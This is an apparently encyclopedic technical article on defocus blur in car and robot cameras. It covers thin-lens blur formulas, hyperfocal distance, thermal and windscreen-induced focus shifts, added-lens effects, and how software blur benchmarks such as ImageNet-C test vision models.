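# Defocus blur and depth of field in camera-based perception

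## How a camera focuses and what depth of field means

Defocus blur is the loss of sharpness that occurs when light from an object converges in front of or behind a camera's image sensor. A lens brings only one distance into exact focus at a time, and objects nearer or farther away look softer. The range of distances that still look acceptably sharp is the depth of field. Photographers often want it shallow, to separate a face from its background. In a car, drone or robot, however, blur can remove detail that software needs to find a pedestrian or estimate the distance to a wall. The blur arises in the optics, before any computation, so a few properties of the camera are enough to calculate its size.

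### Why only one distance is sharp

A single point on an object sends out light in all directions. The part that enters the lens forms a cone, with the lens opening (the aperture) as its base. The lens bends these rays so that they form a second cone behind it, narrowing to a point. For a thin lens, an idealised lens of negligible thickness, the position of that point follows from

1/d + 1/v = 1/f

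Here d is the distance from the lens to the object, and v is the distance behind the lens at which light from the object converges. The focal length f, a property of the lens, is the distance behind the lens at which light from a very distant object converges. As the object moves closer to the lens, v increases.

The sensor is a flat surface at a distance v₀ behind the lens, so only points at one distance from the lens are in exact focus. This focus distance s satisfies 1/s + 1/v₀ = 1/f, where f is the focal length. Light from a nearer point reaches the sensor before it has converged, while light from a farther point has already converged and begun to spread again. Either way, the sensor cuts across a cone of light and records a small round spot, the blur disc, which photographers call the circle of confusion.

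### The size of the blur disc

The cone behind the lens has the aperture diameter A as its base and the distance v as its height. The sensor cuts it at a distance |v − v₀| from the tip. The large triangle, from lens to tip, and the small one, from sensor to tip, have the same angles, so their widths are in the same proportion as their heights:

c/A = |v − v₀|/v

where c is the diameter of the blur disc. Martynov (2026), in *Notes on Images and Communication*, a set of university lecture notes on optics, gives the same proportion with radii in place of diameters. The lens equation then replaces the two distances behind the lens, which are awkward to measure, with the two in front of it. The right-hand side equals v₀ · |1/d − 1/s|, and v₀ equals f·s/(s − f). Lens makers usually state the aperture as an f-number, N = f/A, so that a low number means a wide opening. Putting A = f/N gives

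c = (f²/N)/(s − f) · |d − s|/d

*Depth from Defocus via Direct Optimization* (Jackson, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in reverse to recover distance from blur. Dividing c by the pixel width gives the blur in pixels, the relevant unit for a vision model.

A 16 mm lens at f/1.6 has an aperture 10 mm wide. When the lens is focused at 38 m, light from a point on an object 10 m away converges only 19 micrometres (µm) behind the sensor, but the blur disc is 11.8 µm across. On a sensor with 2.1 µm pixels, the disc is between five and six pixels wide.

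### Depth of field and hyperfocal distance

In most cameras s is far larger than f, and the formula simplifies to c ≈ (f²/N) · |1/d − 1/s|. *FlashReFocus* (2026), a method for changing the focus of an existing picture, uses this form. Blur depends on the difference between the reciprocals of the two distances. The reciprocal of a distance in metres is measured in dioptres, the unit opticians use for spectacles. Equal steps in metres therefore change the blur by different amounts. With the 16 mm lens focused at 20 m, an object at 10 m has three times the blur of an object at 30 m.

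Suppose now that someone decides how much blur to tolerate and calls that diameter c₀. An object counts as sharp as long as |1/d − 1/s| stays below N·c₀/f². The inverse of that limit is a distance,

H ≈ f²/(N·c₀)

and it has a convenient property. A camera focused at H keeps everything from H/2 to infinity within the tolerance. H is the hyperfocal distance, and no other focus setting gives a greater depth of field. (The exact expression adds one focal length, a few millimetres in several metres.) If the same camera focuses at H/2 instead, its depth of field shrinks to the stretch between H/3 and H.

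The table compares two cameras that differ only in focal length. Both have f/1.6 lenses, 2.1 µm pixels and a tolerance of two pixels, so c₀ is 4.2 µm. Each focuses at its own hyperfocal distance.

| | 6 mm lens | 16 mm lens |
|---|---|---|
| Aperture diameter | 3.75 mm | 10 mm |
| Hyperfocal distance H | 5.4 m | 38 m |
| Sharp range | 2.7 m to infinity | 19 m to infinity |
| Blur of an object at 2 m | 3.4 pixels | 36 pixels |
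| Blur of an object at 5 m | 0.1 pixels | 13 pixels |
| Blur of an object at 10 m | 0.9 pixels | 5.6 pixels |
| Blur of a very distant object | 2 pixels | 2 pixels |

The short lens's depth of field includes nearly every distance at which a car could need to see. The long lens leaves the first 19 m outside its depth of field, which is acceptable only if another camera covers that range.

These ranges depend on the blur tolerance as much as on the lens. Sahin (2019), in *Long-Range, High-Resolution Camera Optical Design for Assisted and Autonomous Driving*, designed 19.2 mm lenses for reading traffic signs at 200 m and gives hyperfocal distances of 82 m at f/2 and 102 m at f/1.6. Those distances assume a tolerance of one 2.25 µm pixel; allowing two pixels would halve them. Photographers often set the tolerance at 1/1500 of the picture's diagonal. On one of the car sensors that Sahin lists,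 with a diagonal of 9.28 mm and 2.1 µm pixels, that would allow about three pixels of blur. But this convention is based on what a human eye can make out in a print, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network can tolerate the same blur.

### The ordinary rule for focal length

The formula contains f², so at a fixed f-number and fixed distances a longer focal length gives more blur. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) describes blur as roughly proportional to focal length times aperture radius. At a fixed f-number the aperture radius is proportional to the focal length, so this product also grows with f². If both cameras in the table focus at 38 m, an object at 10 m has a blur disc of 1.7 µm with the 6 mm lens and 11.8 µm with the 16 mm lens, about seven times as large.

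Part of that factor of seven is magnification. The 16 mm lens also makes the object's image 2.7 times larger, so the blur is only 2.7 times larger relative to the object. The rule also assumes that the sensor is where the focus setting requires and that nothing is in front of the lens. A displaced sensor or an added lens can reverse the rule.

Doubling the f-number would halve the blur, but designers of car cameras can raise it only a little. A narrower aperture admits less light, and Sahin chose f/2 and f/1.6 for night driving. Diffraction, the spreading of light waves as they pass through an opening, also increases as the aperture narrows. The formula Martynov derives gives a spot about 2.1 µm across, or one pixel, for a perfectly focused point of green light at f/1.6, and a spot five pixels across at f/8.

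### How blur removes detail

The pattern of light that a lens makes from a single point is its point spread function (PSF). In the simplest model of defocus, the PSF is the blur disc, which is evenly bright and has a hard edge. To blur a whole picture, a program replaces every point of the sharp picture with a copy of the PSF, scaled to that point's brightness, and adds the copies where they overlap. This operation is called convolution.

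Ordinary convolution uses one PSF for the entire picture. This works for a flat poster, but in a street scene the blur disc changes with distance, so Jackson and colleagues calculate a separate PSF for every pixel. They also replace the hard-edged disc with a Gaussian, a spot that fades gradually from its centre. *Defocus Aberration Theory Confirms Gaussian Model in Most Imaging Devices* (2026) supports this choice for most cameras. *FlashReFocus* notes that the disc is a simplification that omits, among other things, the true shape of the aperture, the lens's other faults, and the way a near object hides part of what lies behind it.

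How much convolution weakens detail depends on the detail's size. A wall with soft-edged vertical stripes, alternately bright and dark, shows why. If the stripes are much wider than the blur disc, most discs fall within a single stripe and only the borders mix. If a bright and a dark stripe together are about as wide as the disc, every disc covers nearly as much bright as dark, and the wall looks almost evenly grey. The modulation transfer function (MTF) gives the share of the original contrast that survives at each stripe width. For an even disc, ignoring diffraction and the averaging within each pixel, its values are as follows.

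| Width of one bright and one dark stripe | Contrast left, 2-pixel disc | Contrast left, 8-pixel disc |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99% | 82% |
| 8 pixels | 92% | 18% |
| 4 pixels | 72% | 7%, reversed |
| 2 pixels | 18% | 2%, reversed |

"Reversed" means that past a certain point, defocus produces faint stripes with bright and dark swapped. The MTF can be calculated directly from the PSF. Martynov explains that a Fourier transform splits a picture into stripe patterns of every width and direction, and that convolution then multiplies each pattern by a number. The MTF is the size of each of these numbers, scaled so that the value for an even grey surface is one.

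Engineers often summarise the curve with one figure, MTF50, the level of detail at which half the contrast remains. For an even disc, MTF50 is about 0.7/c, so doubling the disc's diameter halves MTF50. Lens specifications usually set a contrast for a given level of detail instead. Sahin's f/2 design keeps at least half the contrast at 111 line pairs per millimetre, where a line pair is one bright and one dark stripe. On a sensor with 2.25 µm pixels, this pattern repeats every four pixels. Such figures may not predict how well a vision model performs.

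Other faults also soften a picture, each with a PSF of its own:

- Motion blur smears a point along the path that the camera or the object travels during the exposure.
- Astigmatism makes a lens focus at different distances in two perpendicular directions, so that a point stretches into a short line or an oval.
- Coma turns points away from the centre of the picture into small comets, with a bright head and a faint tail.
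- Colour error arises because a lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes along edges.

### What vision models take from edges and texture

Defocus matters to a vision model to the extent that the model relies on fine detail. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from pictures of 16 kinds of object. A standard convolutional network, which passes small filters across the image, kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter reduced the texture, but only 28% after the researchers cut the pictures into small squares and shuffled the squares. They conclude that such networks rely chiefly on local shape.

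That test may understate the harm from defocus because its smoothing filter largely spares edges, while defocus degrades both edges and fine texture. When Burgert and colleagues instead applied Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of two pixels, one measure of fine texture fell to 31% of its original value, and a measure of how well the edges still matched the original fell to 58%.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute the conclusion about shape. They compared Gaussian blur with a distortion that bends shapes, matching the two by how much harder each made it to tell the categories apart. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blur than to the distortion. Vision transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to one another, generally held up better. This result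 is more useful than the earlier one for judging a camera, because it measures the damage from blur itself, whichever kind of information the networks miss. Neither experiment tested detectors, which depend on outlines as well as recognition because they have to find objects that may be only a few dozen pixels tall and draw a box around each.

Models that estimate depth from a single picture use a different mixture of cues. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) examined DINO, a general-purpose vision model that does well at depth tasks without any 3D training. Its depth-related features fall into three main families, which respond to converging perspective lines, shadows, and abrupt changes in fine texture. Mild defocus should leave long lines and soft shadows mostly intact, but it directly alters the changes in texture and could create a false depth cue. A system with two cameras has to match the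 same patch in both images, which requires enough texture in the patch.

### Why most car cameras have fixed focus

Most cameras for driver assistance and self-driving have their focus set at manufacture, so they cannot refocus as a phone camera can when the image blurs. One reason is vibration. According to *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), fixed lenses cope with it best, and drones typically have fixed focus too. Sahin points out that a car can also use several cameras with different focal lengths to cover near and far distances without moving parts. Fixed focus is workable because a lens focused at the hyperfocal distance H keeps everything from H/2 outwards acceptably sharp.

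The weakness is that the focus setting has to remain correct for years. The manufacturer positions the sensor at the sharpest focus for one design temperature. Heat and cold then change how strongly the glass bends light and make the lens elements and housing expand or shrink. Sahin chooses glasses and a housing whose changes cancel out, which in the f/2 design maintains the contrast figure given above from −40 °C to 100 °C.

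Autofocus cameras for cars have begun to appear. Digital Camera World's *Meet the world's FIRST autofocus automotive camera* describes one from Sheba that uses microscopic mechanical actuators. A presentation listed by AutoSens, a vehicle-sensing conference, reported a test of the Sharp-7, an autofocus camera with actuators of this kind, against a fixed-focus camera with the same sensor and lens models. The autofocus camera stayed consistently sharper between −40 °C and +120 °C, while the fixed-focus camera lost sharpness at the extremes.

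## When greater distance or a shorter focal length makes blur stronger

When a properly working camera is focused far away, near objects blur most, and a long lens blurs them more than a short one. If the camera is focused on something near, its sensor is in the wrong place, or there is an extra lens in front of it, blur instead gets stronger with greater distance, a shorter focal length, or both.

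The simplified blur formula covers all these cases if its last term gets a name:

c ≈ (f²/N) · E

E is the focus error in dioptres, which for a camera without faults is |1/d − 1/s|. A displaced sensor or an extra lens changes E but does not change f²/N, so the effect of focal length depends on the fault. Some faults add the same number of dioptres in any camera. Others move a part by a fixed number of micrometres, which causes a larger focus error at a short focal length than at a long one.

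### A healthy camera focused far away

With Sahin's 19.2 mm, f/2 lens focused at its hyperfocal distance of 82 m, greater distance reduces blur wherever the blur is large enough to matter. An object's blur disc is 15 pixels wide at 5 m, 7 pixels at 10 m, 3 pixels at 20 m and one pixel at 41 m, and it vanishes at 82 m. Beyond 82 m the disc grows again but never exceeds one pixel, because 1/d can only fall from 1/82 to zero.

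The focal-length half fails too: at a fixed f-number and focus distance, halving the focal length cuts the blur to a quarter.

### A camera focused on something near

A robot that handles objects at arm's length needs a near focus distance, and an autofocus camera can choose one by mistake. For objects beyond the focus distance, the full blur formula becomes

c = f²/(N(s − f)) · (1 − s/d)

The bracketed term is zero at the focus distance and approaches one as d increases, so blur grows with distance towards a limit of f²/(N(s − f)). Blur is half of this limit at twice the focus distance and 90% of it at ten times the focus distance.

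With a 6 mm lens at f/1.6, 2.1 µm pixels and focus at 1 m, background blur approaches a limit of 10.8 pixels as distance increases. An object at 2 m has 5.4 pixels of blur, one at 5 m has 8.6, and one at 100 m has 10.7. Most of the increase happens in the first few metres, so a car at 50 m is practically as blurred as one at 100 m.

In *Camera-Independent Single Image Depth Estimation from Defocus Blur*, Wijayasingha, Alemzadeh and Stankovic (2023) estimate distance from blur. This flattening limits their method, because blur that hardly changes with distance carries little information about it. Their rule of thumb is that the method works at less than about 2 m. They also point out that one amount of blur can fit two distances. With the focus at 2 m, for instance, objects at 1.5 m and 3 m have blur discs of the same size. The ceiling applies only beyond the focus distance s, and anything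 closer than s/2 is blurrier than the horizon.

The blur at d = s/2 equals the ceiling, so the ceiling can be measured without a distant target. Wijayasingha and colleagues photograph a pattern of circles from 1 m away, first with the focus at 1 m and then at 2 m. The first picture is in focus, so it shows how much the camera softens edges for other reasons, such as noise filtering and the merging of neighbouring pixels. They treat both kinds of blur as Gaussian, which means the squares of their widths add. Subtracting the square of the blur width in the first picture from that in the second therefore gives the square of the defocus width. Because the squares add, a fraction of a pixel of defocus can easily go unnoticed beside the blur that a camera always has.

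A shorter focal length still weakens the blur. Wijayasingha and colleagues list the blur ceiling for several cameras, expressed as the standard deviation of a Gaussian spot. For a Sony 70–200 mm zoom lens at f/2.8, it is 251 at 70 mm and 2,196 at 200 mm, nearly nine times as high. The square of the focal length accounts for a factor of 8.2. The rest comes from the term s − f, which is 10% smaller than s when a 200 mm lens focuses at 2 m.

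### A displaced sensor

In a camera set for very distant objects, the sensor belongs at a distance f behind the lens. Light from an object at distance d converges a little farther back, at about f + f²/d. If the sensor sits δ too far back, it misses that point by |δ − f²/d|. The cone of light is 1/N times as wide as it is long, so

c ≈ |δ − f²/d| / N

The blur is zero at d = f²/δ, the distance at which the camera now focuses. Beyond that distance the formula reads

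c ≈ δ/N − f²/(N·d)

and blur grows with distance, up to δ/N. If the sensor is too far forward instead, the minus sign becomes a plus. Nothing in front of the camera is then in exact focus, and near objects blur most.

The next table gives the blur in pixels for two f/1.6 lenses with 2.1 µm pixels and a sensor displacement of 20 µm.

| Object distance | 6 mm, sensor too far back | 6 mm, sensor too far forward | 12 mm, sensor too far back | 12 mm, sensor too far forward |
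|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.6 | 11.3 | 15.5 | 27.4 |
| 5 m | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 14.5 |
| 10 m | 4.9 | 7.0 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| 100 m | 5.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |

If its sensor were 20 µm too far back, the 6 mm camera would look almost perfectly sharp in a test at 2 m but have nearly six pixels of blur at 100 m. The direction of the error matters as much as its size. With the sensor 20 µm too far forward, the blur at 100 m would be about the same, but the blur at 2 m would be nearly twenty times as large as with the sensor too far back.

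A sensor that sits too far back has the same effect as focusing the camera too near. The 6 mm lens now focuses at 1.8 m and the 12 mm lens at 7.2 m. The focal-length rule changes because the displacement δ is now fixed, while the focus distance depends on the lens. The focus error is δ/f², or 0.56 dioptres for the 6 mm lens and 0.14 dioptres for the 12 mm lens. Multiplying by f²/N to get the blur cancels the focal length, so the bottom row of the table hardly varies. For distant objects, blur in pixels depends almost entirely on the displacement and the f-number.

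If distant objects may have at most two pixels of blur, or 4.2 µm, then at f/1.6 the sensor must stay within 6.7 µm of the position that focuses them, whatever the focal length. In a camera set to its hyperfocal distance, the sensor is already 6.7 µm behind that position, which makes nearby objects sharper but gives distant ones exactly two pixels of blur. Any further movement backwards exceeds the limit. The sensor could move 13 µm forwards before distant objects reached the limit again, although near objects would blur too much well before then.

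### Blur relative to the size of the object

The effect of blur on a vision model depends on the object's width in pixels as well as the blur's. Sahin chose a focal length that would make a sign 200 m away 32 pixels across in the picture, because a sign-reading program required that size. Five pixels of blur would leave about six distinguishable patches across such a sign, but would have little effect on the image of a lorry that fills half of the picture.

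An object of width w at distance d has an image about f·w/d wide. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 100 m is 14 pixels across with the 6 mm lens and 29 pixels with the 12 mm lens. If the sensor is 20 µm too far back, the blur is 5.8 pixels with the 6 mm lens, or 41% of the pedestrian's width, and 5.5 pixels with the 12 mm lens, or 19%. Relative to the size of the object's image, both greater distance and a shorter focal length make the blur much worse.

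The ratio also has a physical meaning. Dividing the blur disc by the object's image width gives

(A/w) · |d − s|/s

where A is the aperture diameter. The quantity A·|d − s|/s is the width of the patch on the object whose light ends up mixed together at a single point on the sensor. For the displaced 6 mm camera, this patch is 20 cm wide at 100 m, enough to merge a leg with the road beside it. For the 12 mm camera it is 10 cm.

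For a given focus distance s, the width of the blur patch is proportional to the aperture diameter, so at equal f-numbers a longer lens produces a wider patch. If both cameras focus at 1 m by design, the patch at 100 m is 37 cm wide for the 6 mm lens and 75 cm for the 12 mm lens. The shorter lens produces the wider patch only when the fault is a fixed displacement, because that brings its focus distance much closer than the longer lens's. At the same f-number, the longer lens also has a wider aperture and a narrower view, so this comparison of two realistic designs does not isolate the effect of focal length.

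Distance affects this measure more than it affects blur in pixels. After the blur disc on the sensor reaches its maximum size, the object's image continues to shrink with distance, so the patch keeps growing in proportion to distance.

### What moves the focus in service

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of vehicle sensor failures, attributes blurred camera images to drifting focal length or autofocus errors. A fixed-focus camera has no autofocus, but its focus can still be off from the start, because manufacturing tolerances give two cameras of the same model slightly different focus. Focus also varies within each image, because a lens focuses a distant scene onto a slightly curved surface while the sensor is flat, which gives the centre and the corners different focus offsets. Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023), in *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*,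 put these offsets in the micrometre range and say that production tolerances usually make them uneven around the centre. A single value of δ for the whole camera is therefore an approximation.

When a glass lens warms up, it expands, which flattens its surfaces and lengthens its focal length, but its refractive index also rises, which shortens the focal length. For a single lens of one common glass, Sahin gives a net increase in focal length of about 4 parts per million per degree Celsius. An aluminium barrel grows by 24 parts per million per degree. Suppose such a barrel holds the sensor one focal length behind a single 19.2 mm lens. After warming by 60 °C, the sensor would be about 23 µm too far back, which at f/2 would blur distant objects by five pixels. Cooling by 60 °C would leave the sensor too far forward by the same amount.

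Sahin's five-element lenses are designed to cancel most of this effect, so it is usually smaller than the single-lens example suggests. But the cancellation depends on accurate expansion data, and Sahin warns that the catalogue values may be wrong outside −30 °C to 70 °C, so makers need to test prototypes at the extremes. Forward-facing cameras usually sit in the cabin, where air-conditioning can moderate the temperature.

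Thermal focus shift also depends on focal length, because a longer lens needs a longer barrel, which expands more. The same 60 °C change would shift the focus of a 6 mm lens by only 7 µm. When the shift is proportional to focal length, a distant object's blur relative to its image size is the same for both lenses, so the shorter lens is no longer at a disadvantage.

In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues (2023) examined a lens from a series-production car camera. They simulated how each part expands and deforms at 85 °C, then passed the deformed surfaces to an optical simulation, which showed that the position of best focus shifted. To check this, they heated ten real lenses on the measuring instrument and found that contrast at 60 line pairs per millimetre changed by about 10% between room temperature and 85 °C.

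That is a moderate change, but 60 line pairs per millimetre is fairly coarse detail. On a sensor with 2.1 µm pixels, the pattern repeats every eight pixels. If defocus alone caused a 10% loss of contrast from perfect focus, a uniform blur disc would be about 4.8 µm wide, or 2.3 pixels. The same disc would remove more than a third of the contrast at 120 line pairs per millimetre. The simulation also showed astigmatism and coma, which imply that the lens had deformed unevenly or that an element had tilted. Moving the sensor to the new best focus would not remove these aberrations.

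*Maintaining Image Quality in High-Resolution Automotive Cameras from -40°C to +105°C* (Ben Mrad, 2025) reports that the performance of an 8-megapixel camera with a glass lens and 2.1 µm pixels fell rapidly at around 60–65 °C, a worse result than for the ten heated lenses. Ben Mrad is president of Sheba, which sells autofocus as the remedy, so the choice of example may be biased. The difference is still plausible, because lens designs differ and small pixels reveal losses of detail that coarser measurements miss.

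A buyer who wants the figure for a particular lens can ask for a through-focus measurement at several temperatures. The tester records contrast at one level of detail while stepping through focus positions. The focus shift is how far the position of peak contrast moves between temperatures. *Innovative Test Method for Validating Image Quality Performance of Automotive Lenses* (Balonek, 2020) calls defocus over temperature the critical metric in this kind of testing and describes a system that covers −25 °C to 105 °C. The main difficulty is that the lens must be in a heated or cooled chamber, and the chamber's window must not shift the focus.

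**Ageing.** Heat also does lasting damage. In *Finite Element Analysis*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2020) compared the common causes of sharpness change in car cameras. They identified the most important as mismatched thermal expansion between parts and creep (slow, permanent deformation under load) in the solder joints under the electronics. Each cycle of warming and cooling strains the joints, which may not return to their original shape. The simulation starts with the curing of the adhesive, because curing slightly deforms the parts before the camera is used.

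In *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) tested detectors by moving the sensor in a modified camera between +30 and −50 µm. These shifts were test settings, not measurements of drift in old cameras. At f/1.6, a 50 µm shift would blur distant objects by 15 pixels.

### Windscreens as weak lenses

Windscreens are curved, and glassmakers can't fully control curvature and thickness over small areas (Wolf, Ulrich and Kapoor, 2023, *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations*). The patch in front of the camera therefore acts as a weak extra lens, whereas a perfectly flat sheet of glass would not change the focus of a camera set for infinity. For distant objects, the patch's power in dioptres is the focus error E.

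The tilt of the glass multiplies that power. For glass with refractive index n, tilted by an angle ε from facing the camera squarely, the factor is

[√(n² − sin²ε)/cos ε − 1] / [(n − 1) · cos ε]

Wolf, Ulrich and Braun checked this with a 0.1 dioptre reference lens in *Novel developments of refractive power measurement techniques in the automotive world* (2023). At a tilt of 59.7°, the formula predicts a factor of 5.6, or 0.56 dioptre, and they measured 0.577 dioptre. At 63°, the angle at which they examined a Volkswagen windscreen in their other 2023 study, the factor is 7.3. The factor applies along the direction of tilt, so a sloping windscreen bends light more strongly in the vertical direction than in the horizontal.

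A windscreen can make a camera's picture sharper in one direction and softer in the other. When Wolf and colleagues put one in front of a driver-assistance camera, contrast on the top and bottom edges of a test square fell from 52% to 39%, but rose from 45% to 52% on the left edge and from 47% to 54% on the right. They attribute this to the focus offsets of the glass and the lens adding up in one direction and partly cancelling in the other. All the changes are well outside the measurement uncertainty, which is under two percentage points.

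A good windscreen and a good camera can therefore perform badly together, and their contrast figures can't simply be multiplied. Wolf and colleagues concluded that measuring a windscreen's MTF on its own is useless for judging the finished system. At an AutoSens conference in October 2025, Gonzague Bonin of the glassmaker Saint-Gobain described a later approach that calculates the MTF of any pairing by combining separate maps of how the windscreen and the lens distort light waves. Unlike contrast figures, these maps preserve the sign of each focus offset.

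When the blur comes from flawed glass in front of the camera, a longer focal length makes it stronger, which is the opposite of the effect with a displaced sensor. Suppose a patch of glass has a flaw of 0.01 dioptre when it stands square to the camera, and 0.073 dioptre at a tilt of 63°. At f/1.6 with 2.1 µm pixels, the tilted patch blurs a distant object by 0.8 pixel with a 6 mm lens and by 5.5 pixels with a 16 mm lens. The longer lens also makes the object's image larger, but the blur is still greater relative to that image. This fits the report by Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024), in *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, that windscreen blur always stayed below one pixel for standard car cameras but no longer does for telephoto ones.

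*Safeguarding AI-based autonomous driving against distribution shifts induced by wavefront aberrations* (Wolf, 2025) reports that car makers have until now left windscreen blur out of their checks on driver assistance. Each windscreen also has its own pattern of flaws, so a model trained on pictures from a few development cars will be given images with different blur in every production car. A camera mounted on the roof would avoid the glass but be exposed to mud and ice.

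Heating the windscreen can further change the image formed through it. In *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield*, Patke and Loya (2026) simulated the effect of the wires that defrost the glass. They first calculated MTF and image displacement for a windscreen of the intended shape. They then used a thermal model to find the uneven temperature around the wires and a structural model to find the resulting deformation, and repeated the optical simulation with the deformed glass. They describe the changes as significant and as a possible threat to lane detection and object recognition. This is a simulation at steady temperature, so measurements on heated windscreens would be needed to show how much focus a camera loses on a winter morning.

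### A stronger lens close to the camera

The two halves of the claim are most easily confused when someone fixes an ordinary magnifying or reducing lens in front of a camera. Let φ be the extra lens's focal length, positive if the lens is convex (thicker in the middle) and negative if it is concave. This φ is independent of f, the camera's own focal length.

Light from an object at distance d spreads as it travels, and on arrival the spread is 1/d dioptres. The extra lens adds a convergence of 1/φ. A camera focused at infinity needs neither, so with the two lenses almost touching, the focus error is

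E = |1/φ − 1/d|

For the 6 mm camera at f/1.6, this gives the following errors and blur discs.

| Extra lens | Object at 6 m | Object at 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, φ = 0.5 m | 1.83 dioptres, 19.6 pixels | 1.92 dioptres, 20.5 pixels |
| Convex, φ = 0.2 m | 4.83 dioptres, 51.8 pixels | 4.92 dioptres, 52.7 pixels |
| Concave, φ = −0.5 m | 2.17 dioptres, 23.2 pixels | 2.08 dioptres, 22.3 pixels |
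| Concave, φ = −0.2 m | 5.17 dioptres, 55.4 pixels | 5.08 dioptres, 54.5 pixels |

Shortening the extra lens's focal length from 0.5 m to 0.2 m multiplies the blur by about two and a half. Doubling the object distance from 6 m changes the blur by less than 5%, because 1/d is already small and falls by only a twelfth of a dioptre. With a convex lens, the blur increases slightly because the divergence of light from the object partly cancels the lens's added convergence, and light from a more distant object diverges less. With a concave lens, the blur decreases slightly because the light's divergence adds to the lens's, and a more distant object adds less.

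A smaller |φ| means more blur here, as long as the focal length of any convex lens is shorter than the object distance d. A very weak convex lens with φ = d would bring the object into perfect focus, and reading glasses work the same way.

The claim about focal length fits this situation well. *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested lenses with focal lengths of 20, 30 and 50 cm held in front of cameras, and attributes the larger depth errors at shorter focal lengths mainly to blur. That finding concerns φ. The claim would be false for the camera's own lens, because at f/1.6 a 12 mm lens would produce four times as much blur as a 6 mm lens behind the same piece of glass.

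### The gap between the extra lens and the camera

"Distance" is also ambiguous because it can mean the gap between the two lenses. Zhou and colleagues varied both this gap (2 to 12 cm) and the object distance (6, 9 and 12 m). The gap can affect blur much more than the object distance does.

Write P for 1/φ − 1/d, the convergence of the light as it leaves the extra lens, with d now measured from that lens. A convex lens makes P positive, and the light then heads for a point 1/P metres away. After it has crossed a gap g, the remaining distance to that point is 1/P − g. The camera therefore receives a stronger convergence than the extra lens produced:

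E = |P / (1 − g·P)|

For a concave lens, P is negative, and the light spreads from an apparent point in front of the camera. The gap moves that point farther away, so the error shrinks. The focus error in dioptres for an object at 6 m is as follows:

| Extra lens | No gap | 2 cm gap | 12 cm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, φ = 0.5 m | 1.83 | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| Convex, φ = 0.2 m | 4.83 | 5.35 | 11.5 |
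| Concave, φ = −0.5 m | 2.17 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Concave, φ = −0.2 m | 5.17 | 4.68 | 3.19 |

With the 0.2 m convex lens, a 12 cm gap between it and the camera lens more than doubles the blur. With no gap, moving the object from 6 m to 12 m increases the blur by about 2%. The formula fails as the gap approaches 1/P, here about 21 cm, where the extra lens forms an image at the camera lens.

The extra blur from a convex lens does less damage than its size suggests, because the gap magnifies the object's image by the same factor, 1/(1 − g·P), as the blur disc. With a concave lens, the gap shrinks both by this factor. The ratio of blur to the object's image width is (A/w) · |d/φ − 1|, which does not depend on g. For the 6 mm camera and a 0.5 m wide pedestrian at 6 m, the blur is 22% of the pedestrian's image width with a convex lens of 0.2 m focal length and 8% with one of 0.5 m, at any of these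 gaps. The ratio grows with object distance, reaching 44% and 17% at 12 m.

The gap affects a depth model differently, because it changes the magnification and so the apparent size of everything behind the extra lens. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller gap changed the estimated depth less. Magnification would produce this result even without blur.

### Effects compared

The table compares blur in pixels at a fixed f-number, and includes blur relative to the object where focal length affects it differently. Relative blur increases with distance in every row except the first, where it increases only beyond the focus distance.

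| Situation | Effect of greater object distance | Effect of shorter focal length |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy camera focused far away | Less blur up to the focus distance, then a slight increase | Less blur |
| Camera focused near, object beyond the focus distance | More blur, up to f²/(N(s − f)) | Less blur |
| Sensor too far back by a fixed δ, object well beyond the focus distance | More blur, up to δ/N | Slightly more blur in pixels; much more relative to the object |
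| Sensor too far forward by a fixed δ | Less blur, down to δ/N | Less blur in pixels; more relative to a distant object |
| Convex extra lens close to the camera, with φ shorter than the object distance | Slightly more blur | More blur if φ is shorter; less if the camera's f is shorter |
| Concave extra lens close to the camera | Slightly less blur | More blur if \|φ\| is shorter; less if the camera's f is shorter |

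## Producing realistic defocus in test images

One way to test a vision model against defocus is to move the sensor of a real camera, as Pandey and colleagues did, and photograph new scenes at each setting. This requires special hardware and a lot of labelling, so most testers instead blur already labelled pictures in software. The crudest methods work on any photographs, while the most realistic need a depth map and a lens design.

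### One disc for the whole picture

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set for image classifiers. It applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, fog and defocus, to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Each kind has five severities. For defocus, a program builds a disc-shaped kernel (a small grid of weights that add up to one), softens the disc's edge slightly and convolves each colour channel with the kernel. In the copy of the code in the machine-learning library YAMLE, the disc's radius is 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels, so the blur discs are about 6 to 20 pixels wide in pictures that are usually 224 pixels across.

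The benchmark divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network, so that hard and easy types of image corruption count equally. On defocus, the later network ResNet-50 made 75% as many errors as AlexNet. Most such gains came from higher accuracy on clean images, not from a smaller drop in accuracy on corrupted ones. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the same corruptions, since the aim is to measure performance on corruptions that weren't in the training data.

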